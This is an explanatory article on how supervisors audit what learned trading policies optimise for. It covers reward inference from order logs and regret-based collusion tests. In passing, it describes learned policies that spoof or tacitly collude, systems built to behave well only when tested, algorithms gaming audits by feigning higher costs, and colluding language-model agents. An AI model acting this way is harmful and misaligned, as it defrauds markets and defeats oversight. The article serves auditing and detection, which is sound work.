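# Auditing what a learned trading policy optimises for

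## How a trading policy is learned, and three meanings of its objective

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides the terms of an order, such as its price, size and timing. European Union law defines the category broadly. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), it covers any program that determines any aspect of a trade beyond routing the order to a venue or processing the transaction afterwards. Programmers have usually written such programs as rules. In some newer systems, developers write only a score, such as profit minus a penalty for risk, and a training procedure searches by trial and error for a way of trading that scores well. This process, called reinforcement learning, produces a trading policy, which is a learned rule that maps what the system observes to the orders it sends. An auditor of such a policy, who may work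 for the firm's own control staff, an outside reviewer, a trading venue or a financial supervisor, has to work out what the policy optimises for and how.

An auditor can start examining a rule-based program by reading its code. AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, a 2023 study by the Dutch conduct supervisor for financial markets, gives examples in code. In one, experienced traders have decided that a rise of more than 1% over the past ten seconds means the price will keep rising, and the program sends a buy order whenever that condition holds. Anyone can ask whether the rule is sensible and check the orders against it. If the firm replaces the traders' condition with a statistical model that has a thousand inputs, the prediction becomes harder to explain, but a programmer still wrote the action that follows from it. The reinforcement-learning version has only two instructions: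 get the current state of the market, and take the best action in that state. The programmer supplies the possible actions but does not know in advance which one the program will take. The auditor finds a short piece of code that computes the reward, and a table or network of numbers, instead of a specification.

### A market maker and its reward

Most exchanges run an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that are waiting for a counterparty. The highest buying price is the best bid, and the lowest selling price is the best ask. The gap between them is the spread, and the midpoint is the price halfway between them. A market maker posts offers on both sides and earns the spread when one trader sells to it and another buys from it. But if sellers keep coming, it builds up an inventory of shares, and a fall in the price can cost it more than it earned from many spreads. It can't simply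 sell everything at once, because a large order uses up the best offers in the book and moves the price against whoever sent it, an effect called market impact.

Suppose a firm trains a policy to do this job. At each step, say once a second, the policy receives a *state*: its inventory, the visible order book, recent price changes. It responds with an *action*, here a new pair of quotes. The training program then computes a *reward*:

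$$r_{t+1} = (W_{t+1} - W_t) - \lambda\, q_{t+1}^2$$

$W$ is the market maker's wealth, its cash plus its shares valued at the midpoint. $q$ is the number of shares it holds, and $\lambda$ is a constant that the developers choose. If the market maker starts with no shares, buys 100 at €99.98 and the midpoint then stands at €99.99, it has made €1. With $\lambda$ at 0.00002, the charge for inventory is €0.20, so the reward is 0.80. On 1,000 shares, ten times as many, the charge would be €20, a hundred times as much. The formula squares $q$ because, if price changes have variance $\sigma^2$, the gain or loss on $q$ shares has variance $\sigma^2 q^2$. The charge therefore tracks the risk of the position as long as volatility stays constant. A research survey by Sun et al. (2023) describes the overall aim of such trading tasks as long-term profit under a certain risk tolerance, and this formula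 is a simple version of that aim.

Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the *return*, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones scaled down:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a reward that comes a hundred steps after the next one gets about 37% of the next one's weight; at 0.9, it gets less than one thirty-thousandth. A firm that changes only $\gamma$ therefore changes what the policy is trained for without changing the reward code, and an auditor who reads the code without the settings can easily miss the change. The policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$ in textbooks, gives the probability of each action in each state, and training looks for the $\pi$ with the highest expected return.

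The formula does not restrict how the profit arises, so spoofing and tacit collusion both raise the reward. Spoofing is a form of market manipulation. For example, a market maker stuck with 1,000 shares could post large buy orders that it will cancel before anyone can trade with them. Other programs that treat a full order book as a sign of demand raise their own bids, and the market maker sells to them at the higher price. In tacit collusion, several participants each keep their spreads wide because, when one undercut the others in the past, the others narrowed their spreads too. Customers therefore pay more than they would under competition, even though the participants never communicated or agreed to anything.

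### How the learning works

The simplest method, Q-learning, keeps a table. Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes the version that he and his colleagues use in simulated markets, where they report both collusion and manipulation. Each row of the table is a state, each column an action, and each cell $Q(s,a)$ holds an estimate of the return from taking that action in that state and acting well afterwards. If the developers divide inventory into 21 bands, the spread into five and the balance of buy and sell orders into five, and allow nine pairs of quotes, the table has 4,725 cells. After every step the program adjusts one of them:

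$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

where $s'$ is the state that came next and the learning rate $\alpha$ is the weight on new experience. Take a cell that stands at 5.00, a reward of 0.80, a best value of 6.00 in the next state, $\gamma$ at 0.99 and $\alpha$ at 0.1. The new evidence points to 6.74, and the cell moves a tenth of the way there, to 5.174. Early in training the program often picks actions at random in order to explore, and it does so less and less as the estimates improve. The finished policy looks up the row and takes the column with the highest number. An auditor can print the whole table, though a printout of 4,725 numbers is not yet an explanation.

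A table cannot cope with hundreds of continuous inputs, so developers often use a neural network instead. Policy-gradient methods train a network that takes the state as input and gives the probability of each action as output. The program lets the network trade for a while, compares the return that followed each action with the return it had expected in that state, and shifts the network's weights:

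$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, and $A_t$ is how much better or worse an action turned out than expected. Training makes actions that turned out better than expected more probable in similar states, and those that turned out worse less probable. No weight is labelled with a concept such as "inventory". The training program computes the reward and uses it to adjust the weights, but the reward is not part of the network, and the finished policy can run without it.

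Before a language model is used for trading, its developers train it to predict the next fragment of text in a very large body of writing, and then to follow instructions. A firm can then turn it into a trading policy by describing the market in words and figures, sampling several answers that each contain an order, scoring them by the profit that would have followed, and raising the probability of the text in the better answers. The trading reward therefore changes a model that earlier training has already shaped. A firm may also skip this step and prompt an existing model to trade for profit. In that case no one has written a numerical reward for trading, and any objective the model has comes from its earlier training and the wording of the prompt.

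### Specified, recovered, pursued

People use "objective" for three different things here, and an audit goes wrong if it slides from one to another.

The *specified reward* is the numerical score that the developers wrote and used in training. For the market maker, it is the change in wealth minus $\lambda q^2$. Anyone with the right files can look it up.

A *recovered reward* is one that an auditor infers. Suppose a trading venue's surveillance team has six months of the market maker's orders and notices that it lowers both quotes whenever it holds too many shares, which makes it more likely to sell and less likely to buy. The team uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour, to look for a reward that would make this conduct a good choice. It chooses profit minus a multiple of $\sigma^2 q^2$, a charge that grows with volatility. Over six calm months,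 this reward fits the orders as well as the firm's own formula does. But if the standard deviation of price changes, $\sigma$, doubles in a turbulent week, the team's charge quadruples while the firm's stays the same, so the team would predict a much sharper cut in inventory than would be optimal under the specified reward.

The *pursued objective* is what the trained policy steers towards, including in situations unlike its training. Suppose the firm's simulator contained only customers with no special information, so that nearly every trade earned the market maker half a spread. Steering towards as many trades as possible at low inventory would then score almost the same as steering towards profit, and training on scores alone would do little to favour one over the other. In live trading, some counterparties get news a second before the policy does, and trades with them lose money. A policy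 that pursued profit would widen its quotes, while one that pursued trades would keep quoting tightly and lose a little each time. In the second case, an auditor who read the reward code and reported "profit less inventory risk" would be describing what the firm intended rather than what the policy pursues. A policy may also have no single objective, since a network can be a patchwork of responses that looks like the pursuit of profit under some conditions and like nothing in particular under others.

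A policy also has a *strategy*, which is how it would act in each situation, including situations that have not occurred. Two market makers can pursue the same objective while one sheds surplus shares by shading its quotes and the other spoofs. The reward code does not distinguish between them because it does not include cancelled orders. A supervisor who suspects manipulation mainly needs to know the strategy. A risk manager deciding whether to leave the policy running in a market it has never traded in has more use for the pursued objective, if there is one, because it gives some basis for predicting behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

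### What an auditor can get hold of

How much of this an auditor can find out depends on access, which comes in roughly four levels.

| Access | What the auditor can do with it | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Order records only: a time-stamped log of orders, changes, cancellations and fills | Reconstruct past conduct and set it against the market at the time | The firm; a venue, for its own order book; a supervisor, through reports and requests |
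| The ability to query the policy | Feed in chosen market states and record the orders that come back | The firm's developers and testers; a reviewer whom the firm admits |
| The trained weights (or the Q-table) | Examine the internal computation, and alter it to see what changes | The developers; an outside vendor, if the firm rents the model |
| The full training record: reward code, data or simulator, settings, saved versions, retraining history | Check what the developers trained for, compare versions, repeat the training | The developers, if they kept it; for a bought-in model, largely the vendor |

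The boundaries between the levels are less firm than they look in a table. At the first level, EU rules give supervisors some help by requiring firms to name the algorithm behind each transaction they report. But the AFM asks when an updated algorithm becomes a new one, and until that is settled, one name in the reports may cover several retrained policies that behave differently. At the second level, EU rules require firms to test trading algorithms in an environment separate from live trading, so a place to run queries should exist, but an outsider would need the firm's permission or a legal right to use it. A policy that keeps learning while it trades may also respond differently to the same query a week later.

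A firm that trades through a rented commercial language model might only be able to query its own policy, contrary to the usual assumption that the firm has the fullest access to it. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) surveyed firms in EU securities markets and found that 81% of the uses of generative AI relied on commercial models, though most of those uses were office work such as drafting and summarising, not trading.

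### How widely firms use learned policies

Outsiders cannot count the learned policies in use, so the remaining option is to ask the firms. Goldstein says researchers have no data on which market participants rely on which algorithms, and gives this as a reason for working with simulations.

In 2022, the AFM surveyed several Dutch firms that trade at high speed with their own money, using a questionnaire and interviews. Between 80% and 100% of these firms' equity and futures algorithms had a machine-learning component. Almost all of the machine learning was supervised, meaning that a model learns from past examples with known answers. The models predicted prices, often from hundreds or thousands of inputs, and hard-coded rules determined what the program did with each prediction. The AFM found no reinforcement learning in use. Most of the firms thought it might become promising, and the AFM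 expected that others in algorithmic trading were already applying it. The AFM cautioned that its sample did not represent high-frequency trading in general, and the fieldwork is now four years old.

ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, ran a broader survey in the third quarter of 2025. The 728 responses listed 836 uses of AI, including ten in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading. ESMA's presentation of the results does not separate live systems from trials among those thirteen, and it has no category for reinforcement learning.

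ESMA and the AFM reached different firms, which may explain the gap between ESMA's count of thirteen and the AFM's 80% to 100%. Only eight of ESMA's respondents were Dutch, against 184 from Portugal and 135 from Malta, and a third had ten staff or fewer. Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal* notes that participation was voluntary, and ESMA did not claim that the results were representative. Wording may also matter. The AFM noticed that a firm might deny using machine learning in its trading and then agree that its algorithms take a price or volatility figure from a machine-learning model. ESMA's count is therefore weak evidence that learned components are rare, and no evidence either way about reinforcement learning.

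The third account comes from the industry. The Financial Markets Standards Board, a private body whose members include large trading firms, published FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026) after discussions with practitioners. Those practitioners described AI being used mostly in small modules that feed a larger system, such as forecasts of price or liquidity, with human supervision and independent limits on what the system can send to the market. To the FMSB's understanding, generative AI was not being used to trade directly. Reinforcement learning appears in two illustrative case studies, neither of which reports on a named firm's system. In one, a currency dealer uses it to time orders and adjust client prices. In the other, two dealers use learning agents to set spreads and sizes in corporate bonds. The FMSB's members have an interest in showing that their existing controls suffice, but their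 description agrees with AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), in which the supervisor judges that fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not widespread.

The most direct statement that reinforcement learning is in live use concerns order execution, which means breaking a large order into small ones to limit market impact. *Summary and key findings from ESMA's TRV on AI*, a digest of an article that ESMA published in 2023, lists reinforcement learning as a method for choosing the size and timing of the small orders. ESMA economist Bagattini (2024) described self-updating methods of this sort as cutting-edge in some applications but "still rare in practice". *Machine learning could solve optimal execution problem*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reported that JP Morgan was testing reinforcement learning for its trading schedule, which does not establish that the bank deployed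 it. Research is far ahead of documented live use, and *The Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Finance* (2024) reviews 167 publications. Overall, supervised models inside hand-written programs are well documented in live trading. There is some evidence that learned execution policies are also in live use, but most of it gives no names or numbers. For learned market makers like the one above, the evidence is mainly research and the FMSB's hypothetical dealers.

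### Five views on where to look

There are five views on where an auditor should begin with a learned policy. The first is that order records are enough, because a reward that explains the policy's past conduct will also predict what it does next. The second is that past orders fit too many explanations, so the auditor must experiment on the policy by changing the conditions it faces and measuring how it responds. The third is that the auditor should examine the trained network, because whatever guides the policy's decisions must be somewhere in its internal computation. The fourth is that the auditor should start with the reward code and the training record, which show what the developers trained for without the auditor having to infer it. The fifth is that supervisors should judge conduct and leave the objective alone. Most of the trading firms in the AFM's study took a similar view, that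 an algorithm should be judged by its orders, however it arrived at them.

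## The view that order records are enough

An exchange logs every order it receives. In *Gaussian Process-Based Algorithmic Trading Strategy Identification* (2015), Yang, Qiao and colleagues used a month of these logs for the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of US shares. Each entry identified the account and the trader, gave the price, quantity and time to the millisecond, and recorded whether the message placed, changed or cancelled an order. The researchers could use these entries to rebuild the order book as it stood at any moment. Several of them had worked as staff or contractors for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which supervises US futures markets. A supervisor with logs like these can begin an audit without the firm's code or cooperation.

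Around 10,000 accounts traded the E-mini on a typical day that month. A supervisor would need different techniques to look inside a hand-written program, a Q-table and a language model, but their orders all arrive in the same format, so one method can compare them. The supervisor can also use this comparison to see whether a learned market maker sheds its inventory much as conventional market makers do, or does something that none of them does.

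Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, give further reasons for working from records, though they study algorithms that set prices for goods. They point out that one can learn little from a deep neural network's source code about how it will behave. Simulated tests can cover only a small part of the situations a pricing algorithm may meet, and a firm could build a system that behaves well only when it is being tested, as Volkswagen did with the emissions of its diesel cars. Records of live trading avoid this problem because they show what the policy did when money was at stake.

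Past orders cover only market conditions that have already occurred. The boldest claim of this view is that an auditor who can work out the reward behind those orders can also compute which orders would score best in a crash, or in a market where the policy has never traded.

### Inferring a reward from orders

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would make the observed actions good choices. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published an early and influential version in 2000 that uses linear programming, a routine technique for finding the best values of many unknowns subject to linear inequalities. Yang and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to the order book.

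The researchers first divided market conditions into states using five quantities. Four measure whether buy or sell orders dominate at the best, second-best, third-best and fifth-best prices in the order book, and the fifth is the trader's own inventory. Each quantity is high or low if it is more than 1.96 standard deviations above or below its average, and neutral otherwise, which makes $3^5 = 243$ states. A trader can place or cancel an order in any of ten price ranges, or buy or sell immediately at the market price, which makes 22 actions. The researchers then used the market data to estimate, for each action, a 243 by 243 table of the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

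The last step is to choose the reward. Suppose the auditor assigns a number $r(s)$ to each state. Write $P_\pi$ for the transition probabilities under the trader's observed actions and $P_a$ for those under some alternative action $a$. If the trader goes on acting as observed, the expected return from each state is $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which the auditor has to assume. The observed actions are at least as good as the alternative in every state if

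$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r \ge 0.$$

A market maker with only two states illustrates this. It is either flat, with no inventory, or long, with too many shares. When flat, it always quotes the same way and is equally likely to be flat or long a second later. When long, it lowers its quotes and has an 80% chance of being flat a second later, compared with 30% if it left them alone. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the expected return from the flat state exceeds that from the long state by $(r_{\text{flat}} - r_{\text{long}})/1.27$. Lowering the quotes makes the flat state 50 percentage points more likely, so the advantage of lowering them is half that difference in expected return. This behaviour therefore makes sense under any reward that is higher in the flat state than in the long one.

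That leaves a great many rewards. Even a reward of zero everywhere satisfies the inequality, because a trader who gains nothing from any state has no reason to prefer one action to another. Ng and Russell's answer was to pick the reward that makes the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty on large rewards:

$$\max_r \; \sum_s \beta(s) - \lambda \sum_s |r(s)|$$

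Here $\beta(s)$ is the margin over the best alternative in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty. Ng and Russell also cap the size of each $r(s)$, since otherwise the program could widen the margin by scaling up every reward. With a cap of 1 and a small $\lambda$, the program gives the flat state +1 and the long state −1. An auditor would correctly conclude that the market maker avoids inventory, but couldn't tell from these values how strongly, because their size comes from the cap and not from the orders.

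The choice of states also limits which rewards the auditor can find. Yang and colleagues' five quantities don't include volatility, so their version could not have distinguished a fixed inventory charge from one that rises with volatility.

Real traders do not always take the same action in the same state. In one example state from Yang and colleagues, a trader took each of its two most frequent actions 30% of the time and each of five others between 7% and 11% of the time. The linear program has to treat one action as the trader's choice and ignore the rest. Maximum-entropy methods instead assume that the trader takes each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from action $a$ in state $s$, with a small bonus for unpredictability. If two actions are worth 2 and 1, the trader takes the better one 73% of the time, but this falls to 52%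 if they are worth 1.1 and 1. The auditor then looks for the reward that makes the whole observed sequence of actions most probable, so an occasional poor action makes a reward less likely without ruling it out.

In its basic form, the maximum-entropy method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as inventory and the volume in the book, so the auditor only has to find the weights. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function, removes that restriction. It assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs, and it can fit curves as well as straight lines. An auditor who has seen a trader act with inventories of two and four contracts also gets an estimate for three. Yang and colleagues' Gaussian-process version gives a separate reward to each combination of state and action. In each state it ranks the trader's most frequent actions above all the others,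 then searches for rewards that make these rankings probable. The auditor can therefore use the less common actions too, and needs fewer observations of each state.

### Telling traders apart

Yang, Paddrik and colleagues (2012), in *Behavior based learning in identifying High Frequency Trading strategies*, tried the linear program on a simulated E-mini market. Using the rewards they inferred, they separated high-frequency trading from other strategies with more than 90% accuracy. The paper also covers spoofing, but the 90% figure does not apply to it. Simulation suited the method because the researchers could run the market until they had seen each trader's whole policy, and they knew which strategy each trader followed.

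Neither is true of a real exchange. *Algorithmic trading behavior identification using reward learning method* (Yang, Qiao and colleagues, 2014) compared the linear and Gaussian-process versions on real E-mini logs, and the 2015 article describes that comparison in detail. The comparison covers the ten accounts with the highest trading volume over 20 trading days. (A table in the article puts these days in October 2012, but the dates fall on weekdays in October 2010.) For each account, the researchers took four two-hour windows a day, 80 in all, and inferred a reward from each window. For each pair of accounts, they then trained a classifier on 60 windows to recognise which account a reward came from, and tested it on the other 20.

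Guessing would be right half the time in such a test. The classifier was right 60.4% of the time on average with rewards from the linear program, and it did no better than guessing for eight of the 45 pairs. With rewards from the Gaussian process, it was right 96.5% of the time, and 80% on the hardest pair. The article's conclusion gives the improvement as 6%, which doesn't match its tables.

The 96.5% figure is probably too high. The two morning windows overlap by an hour, as do the two afternoon ones, and the researchers divided the windows at random. Around three-quarters of the test windows would therefore have shared an hour of orders with a window from the training set. The linear version had the same advantage and still did badly, so the overlap cannot explain the whole result. It would be stricter to train the classifier on the first three weeks and test it on the fourth.

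The larger difficulty for an auditor is that the score measures how well the classifier recognised accounts from their inferred rewards, not whether those rewards were right. A wrong reward can still identify an account if it is wrong in the same way every time. Nobody outside the firms knew what any of the ten accounts was pursuing, so the researchers could not check whether any of the inferred rewards were right.

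Yang and colleagues also grouped the accounts by the similarity of their rewards. They wanted to improve on existing rules that sort accounts by trading volume and inventory. Those rules were unstable, with only 36% of about 120 high-volume accounts staying in one category over the four weeks. The Gaussian-process version set apart the same three of the ten accounts that the researchers had picked out by eye from volumes and end-of-day positions. The linear version found two of them. In a second set of ten accounts, both versions agreed with the researchers' reading of the charts. This agreement is mild evidence that the groups are meaningful. But the researchers had no true labels, and anyone with the logs can look at volumes and closing positions without inferring a reward.

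Recognition is still useful for surveillance. If the windows from one account suddenly stop resembling its earlier ones, the firm may have retrained or replaced the policy, and a supervisor who notices can ask about it. This helps because a single algorithm name in the transaction reports can cover several versions.

### Recovering a reward that the researchers chose

To check whether an inferred reward is right, researchers need a trader whose reward they already know. Roa-Vicens, Chtourou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Limit Order Book Dynamics*, built one in a very small artificial market. At each step, three simple traders each place one order at the best bid or the best ask, and an expert trader tries to match as many of these orders as it can. The expert may hold at most five units, long or short, and an episode lasts no more than five steps. In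 one version the expert's reward is linear, and equals the number $m$ of orders that it matches. In the other, it is

$$r = 1 - e^{-\alpha (m - \beta |i|)}$$

where $i$ is the expert's inventory, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set its aversion to risk. Under this formula each further matched order adds less than the one before, and inventory counts against the expert.

The researchers gave three methods between 512 and 16,384 demonstrations of the expert's trading. All three did fairly well on the linear reward. On the exponential reward, the maximum-entropy method, which uses a weighted sum, did much worse than the Gaussian process and the researchers' own method. Their method first estimates the reward at each state the expert visited, then trains a Bayesian neural network (a network that keeps a range of plausible values for each weight) to estimate the reward at other states. With many demonstrations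 the Bayesian network did best, and it ran faster than the Gaussian process.

Roa-Vicens and colleagues scored each method by computing the best policy under the recovered reward, letting it trade, and measuring how much less of the true reward it earned than the expert. They did not compare the recovered reward with the true one directly, because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. A small difference in earnings means that the recovered reward leads to good trading in this particular market. An auditor hopes that it would also lead to the expert's trading in a different market, which the experiment did not test. The task was also easier than auditing real logs, because the market was so simple that the researchers could calculate the transition probabilities exactly, whereas an auditor has to estimate them.

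A second experiment came closer to real conditions. Roa-Vicens, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial recovery of agent rewards from latent spaces of the limit order book*, trained a neural network to simulate the order book for Tencent shares in Hong Kong, using data from sixty trading days between January and March 2018. Three agents learned to trade in this simulator, each with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the researchers recorded 100 runs of 1,000 steps from each. The observed traders were therefore learned policies, which may not be true of the E-mini accounts.

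The researchers used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to recover the rewards. One network produces trading decisions, and a second learns to tell them from the expert's. The second network's output becomes the reward that trains the first, and the two improve in turn. For comparison, the researchers also used adversarial imitation, a related method that copies the expert's behaviour without trying to extract a reward that would hold in other conditions. They tested the resulting policies on market data from April.

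| Algorithm that trained the expert | Expert's average return | Policy from recovered reward | Policy from imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage actor-critic | 5,047 | 2,433 (48%) | 1,563 (31%) |
| Double deep Q-learning | 4,177 | 2,151 (51%) | 1,575 (38%) |
| Policy gradient | 1,483 | 1,268 (85%) | 1,029 (69%) |

These figures partly support the prediction claim. In all three cases, the policy from the recovered reward earned more in April than the policy from imitation, as one would expect if objectives carry over to new conditions better than habits do. But for the two better experts, the policy from the recovered reward earned only about half as much as the expert, so it must have traded differently in ways that matter. The 85% in the last row is for the weakest expert, whose own returns were low and erratic. An auditor who used these recovered rewards to forecast the experts' trading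 in a new month would have had some success with the general direction but little reason to trust the details.

### Checking orders against a stated objective

An auditor can also leave the policy's reward alone and state an objective in advance, then check whether the records fit it. For a supervisor worried about collusion, the natural choice is an honest seller's objective, which is to earn as much as possible given what competitors are charging. Hartline and colleagues turn this idea into a statistical test based on *calibrated regret*, also called swap regret. The auditor gathers all the occasions on which a seller chose a particular price and works out whether some other price would have earned more on those same occasions. In symbols, it is

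$$\max_f \; \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ u_t(f(p_t)) - u_t(p_t) \right]$$

where $p_t$ is the price in round $t$, and $u_t(p)$ is the profit that price $p$ would have earned in that round with everyone else's prices unchanged. The function $f$ is a replacement rule, which swaps each price for another or leaves it as it is.

Suppose a market maker has posted 100 wide quotes and 100 narrow ones. The wide quotes earned €4 each, and narrow quotes would have earned €5 each in their place. The narrow quotes earned €6 each, and wide quotes would have earned €3 each in their place. Replacing only the wide quotes would have added €1 on 100 occasions, or €0.50 per quote over all 200. Replacing only the narrow quotes would have lost €1.50 per quote, and making both swaps would have lost €1 per quote. The first swap gains the most, so the calibrated regret is €0.50 per quote.

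A market maker that keeps its spread wide only because its rivals would retaliate has positive regret. The regret calculation holds the rivals' quotes in each round fixed and leaves out their later responses, so by that measure a narrower quote would have earned more each time. If two sellers both drive their regret towards zero, they reach an equilibrium of a single-round version of the game. As Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains, threats don't work in such a game because there is no later round in which to carry them out.

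A simpler test would compare a seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned, but a seller with private information can collude and still pass it. Hartline and colleagues give an example with two sellers whose customers value each product at anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. If each seller charged one fixed price and they competed, the prices would be about 0.50 and 0.55. Instead, the second seller always charges 0.66. The first, whose cost is 0.10 a unit, can recognise customers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. On these figures, the first seller earns about 0.178 per customer, and the best single price would have earned 0.177, so it passes the test. But if it had kept the low price and charged 0.60 instead of 0.66, it would have earned 0.191. Calibrated regret detects this because it examines each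 price separately. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) add in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that an opponent can manipulate an algorithm that meets only the weaker standard into charging prices above the competitive level.

The test permits sellers to move their prices together. Hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays, when they all expect more guests, and market makers may all widen their spreads before an economic announcement. In each case, the sellers are responding to the same information. Calibrated regret does not require the auditor to know that information, because any effect it has on a seller's decisions appears as differences in the prices the seller chooses.

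### Costs, luck and unobserved profits

A supervisor rarely knows a seller's costs. Hartline and colleagues therefore let it set a plausible range, compute the regret for every cost in that range, and use the lowest result. A seller can exploit this by acting as though its costs were higher than they are. Suppose a seller whose true cost is €2 a unit sells five units an hour at €6 and would sell seven at €5. It makes a profit of €20 an hour but could have made €21 at the lower price. If its cost were €3, however, €6 would be the better price, with a profit of €15 against €14. A supervisor whose range included €3 would have to pass the seller. Hartline, Wang and Zhang show that algorithms can indeed pass in this way. In the 2024 paper, Hartline and colleagues defend the method by arguing that human sellers can do the same, and that a court cannot read their minds either.

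Luck also affects a finite record, so the auditor sets a target level of regret and collects enough rounds that a seller whose true regret is at or below the target should almost always pass, while one whose regret is at least twice the target, even at the most favourable cost in the range, should almost always fail. With a target of €0.25, the market maker with a regret of €0.50 would almost certainly fail, provided no cost in the range reduced the regret from its wide quotes. The test offers no guarantee for sellers between the two levels.

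The market-maker example took the alternative profits as known. In practice nobody observes what a narrow quote would have earned at a moment when the policy posted a wide one. Hartline and colleagues estimate this from the policy's own randomness, with a standard technique called propensity scoring. If the policy chose price $p$ with probability $\pi_t(p)$, the estimate of what $p$ would have earned in round $t$ is

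$$\hat{u}_t(p) = \begin{cases} u_t(p_t)/\pi_t(p) & \text{if the policy posted } p \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose that on each of 100 similar occasions the policy has a 90% chance of posting a wide quote and a 10% chance of posting a narrow one. It will post about ten narrow quotes. If each earns €5, the formula divides by 0.1 and counts it as €50, so ten quotes total €500, or €5 per occasion. The estimate is right on average, but it is based on only about ten quotes, and it would be based on about one if the policy posted narrow quotes 1% of the time.

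Hartline and colleagues' test weakens the claim that order records are enough, because it needs the probability with which the policy chose each quote. The exchange's log contains the quote but not this probability, so the firm has to record it as it trades. The 2024 version of the test also requires the policy to give every price some chance. A finished Q-table that always takes the action with the highest value gives the alternatives none, so the auditor cannot estimate what they would have earned. Hartline and colleagues argue that a firm can add the necessary randomness and record-keeping to any good pricing algorithm at little cost. The 2025 version relaxes this second requirement. It uses *pessimistic* calibrated regret, the highest regret compatible with the data, and can therefore audit algorithms that never try some prices. Under either version, a supervisor would have to make firms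 keep additional data before it could run the test.

### What a pass or a fail means

A seller that passes set prices close to the most profitable ones available in each round, given some cost that the supervisor considers plausible and the information that its prices reveal. The seller may still have pretended to have higher costs. A pass also does not show that the policy optimises for profit, since a policy that optimises for something else may set the same prices as long as the two objectives agree.

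A policy that passes the test may also still be manipulating the market. The test takes other traders' bids as given, even if a spoofer's own orders have raised them, so the spoofer's sale price may well be the best response. An auditor who applied the test only to completed sales could find zero regret and pass a spoofer.

A seller that fails the test may just be bad at setting prices. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes the test as a way to find both sellers whose algorithms make statistical mistakes and those whose algorithms have learned collusive strategies such as tit-for-tat. This may not matter to a regulator that wants to require good pricing algorithms, since algorithms that pass are available to everyone. But an auditor trying to explain a particular policy's conduct most needs to know whether the policy has learned to collude or is making mistakes,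 and a failed test doesn't show which.

A reinforcement-learning policy can even fail the test because it optimises well. With a discount factor of 0.99 and one decision a second, training gives substantial weight to profits a minute or more away, including those that depend on how rivals react to the policy's own quotes. If wide quotes now keep rivals' quotes wide later, the specified reward favours wide quotes, and a policy that pursues this reward will have positive regret when the auditor assesses each round separately. Hartline and colleagues accept this consequence, and regard learning methods that take rivals' reactions into account as a problem for pricing. But the test therefore measures a policy against the auditor's objective, which may differ from both the specified reward and the objective the policy pursues.

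Market making also fits the theory less well than shopkeeping does. Hartline and colleagues assume that a seller's cost per unit stays the same from round to round. For a market maker, the cost of buying another share depends on how many it already holds and on what the counterparty knows, and it can change within a second. The 100 wide quotes in the example might have come when the market maker already held too many shares and was sensibly avoiding buying more. An auditor who counted only the earnings from the spread would still find a regret of €0.50. To avoid this, the auditor would have to include an inventory charge in the stated objective and know how large it should be.

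*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes a conspiracy that the test would miss for a different reason. The members coordinate their bids, but each member's bids, taken alone, have the same distribution as under competition. A test that compares one member's prices with a competitive benchmark therefore flags the conspiracy no more often than it wrongly flags an honest market. Calibrated regret does not help. Honest bidders in real markets also make errors, so their regret is above zero, and the supervisor has to set the threshold high enough for them to pass. Coordination does not push the conspirators' regret above that threshold, so they pass too. On real bidding data, a coalition of five takes between 4.6% and 10.6% of seller revenue, depending on how one estimates the ordinary noise in the market.

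A supervisor that holds every participant's records could look for such coordination directly by checking whose bids move together. This is an advantage over a test that examines one seller at a time. But the hotels' prices also move together, and the supervisor would have to know what information the bidders had in common to tell the two cases apart.

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also measures collusion among language models in terms of regret, but against a different benchmark. It studies groups of language-model agents that talk to one another while they work on a shared task, and some of the agents may form a coalition that pursues its own goal at the group's expense. The paper sets the task up as a formal optimisation problem, so the best result that full cooperation could achieve is known, and it measures collusion by how far the group falls short of that result.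 In a market, colluding agents could score low on this measure. Two market makers that jointly keep their spreads wide may be close to the best result for the pair, so they would have little regret by a cooperative standard but high calibrated regret. An auditor who reads that a trading agent has "low regret" therefore needs to know which benchmark was used.

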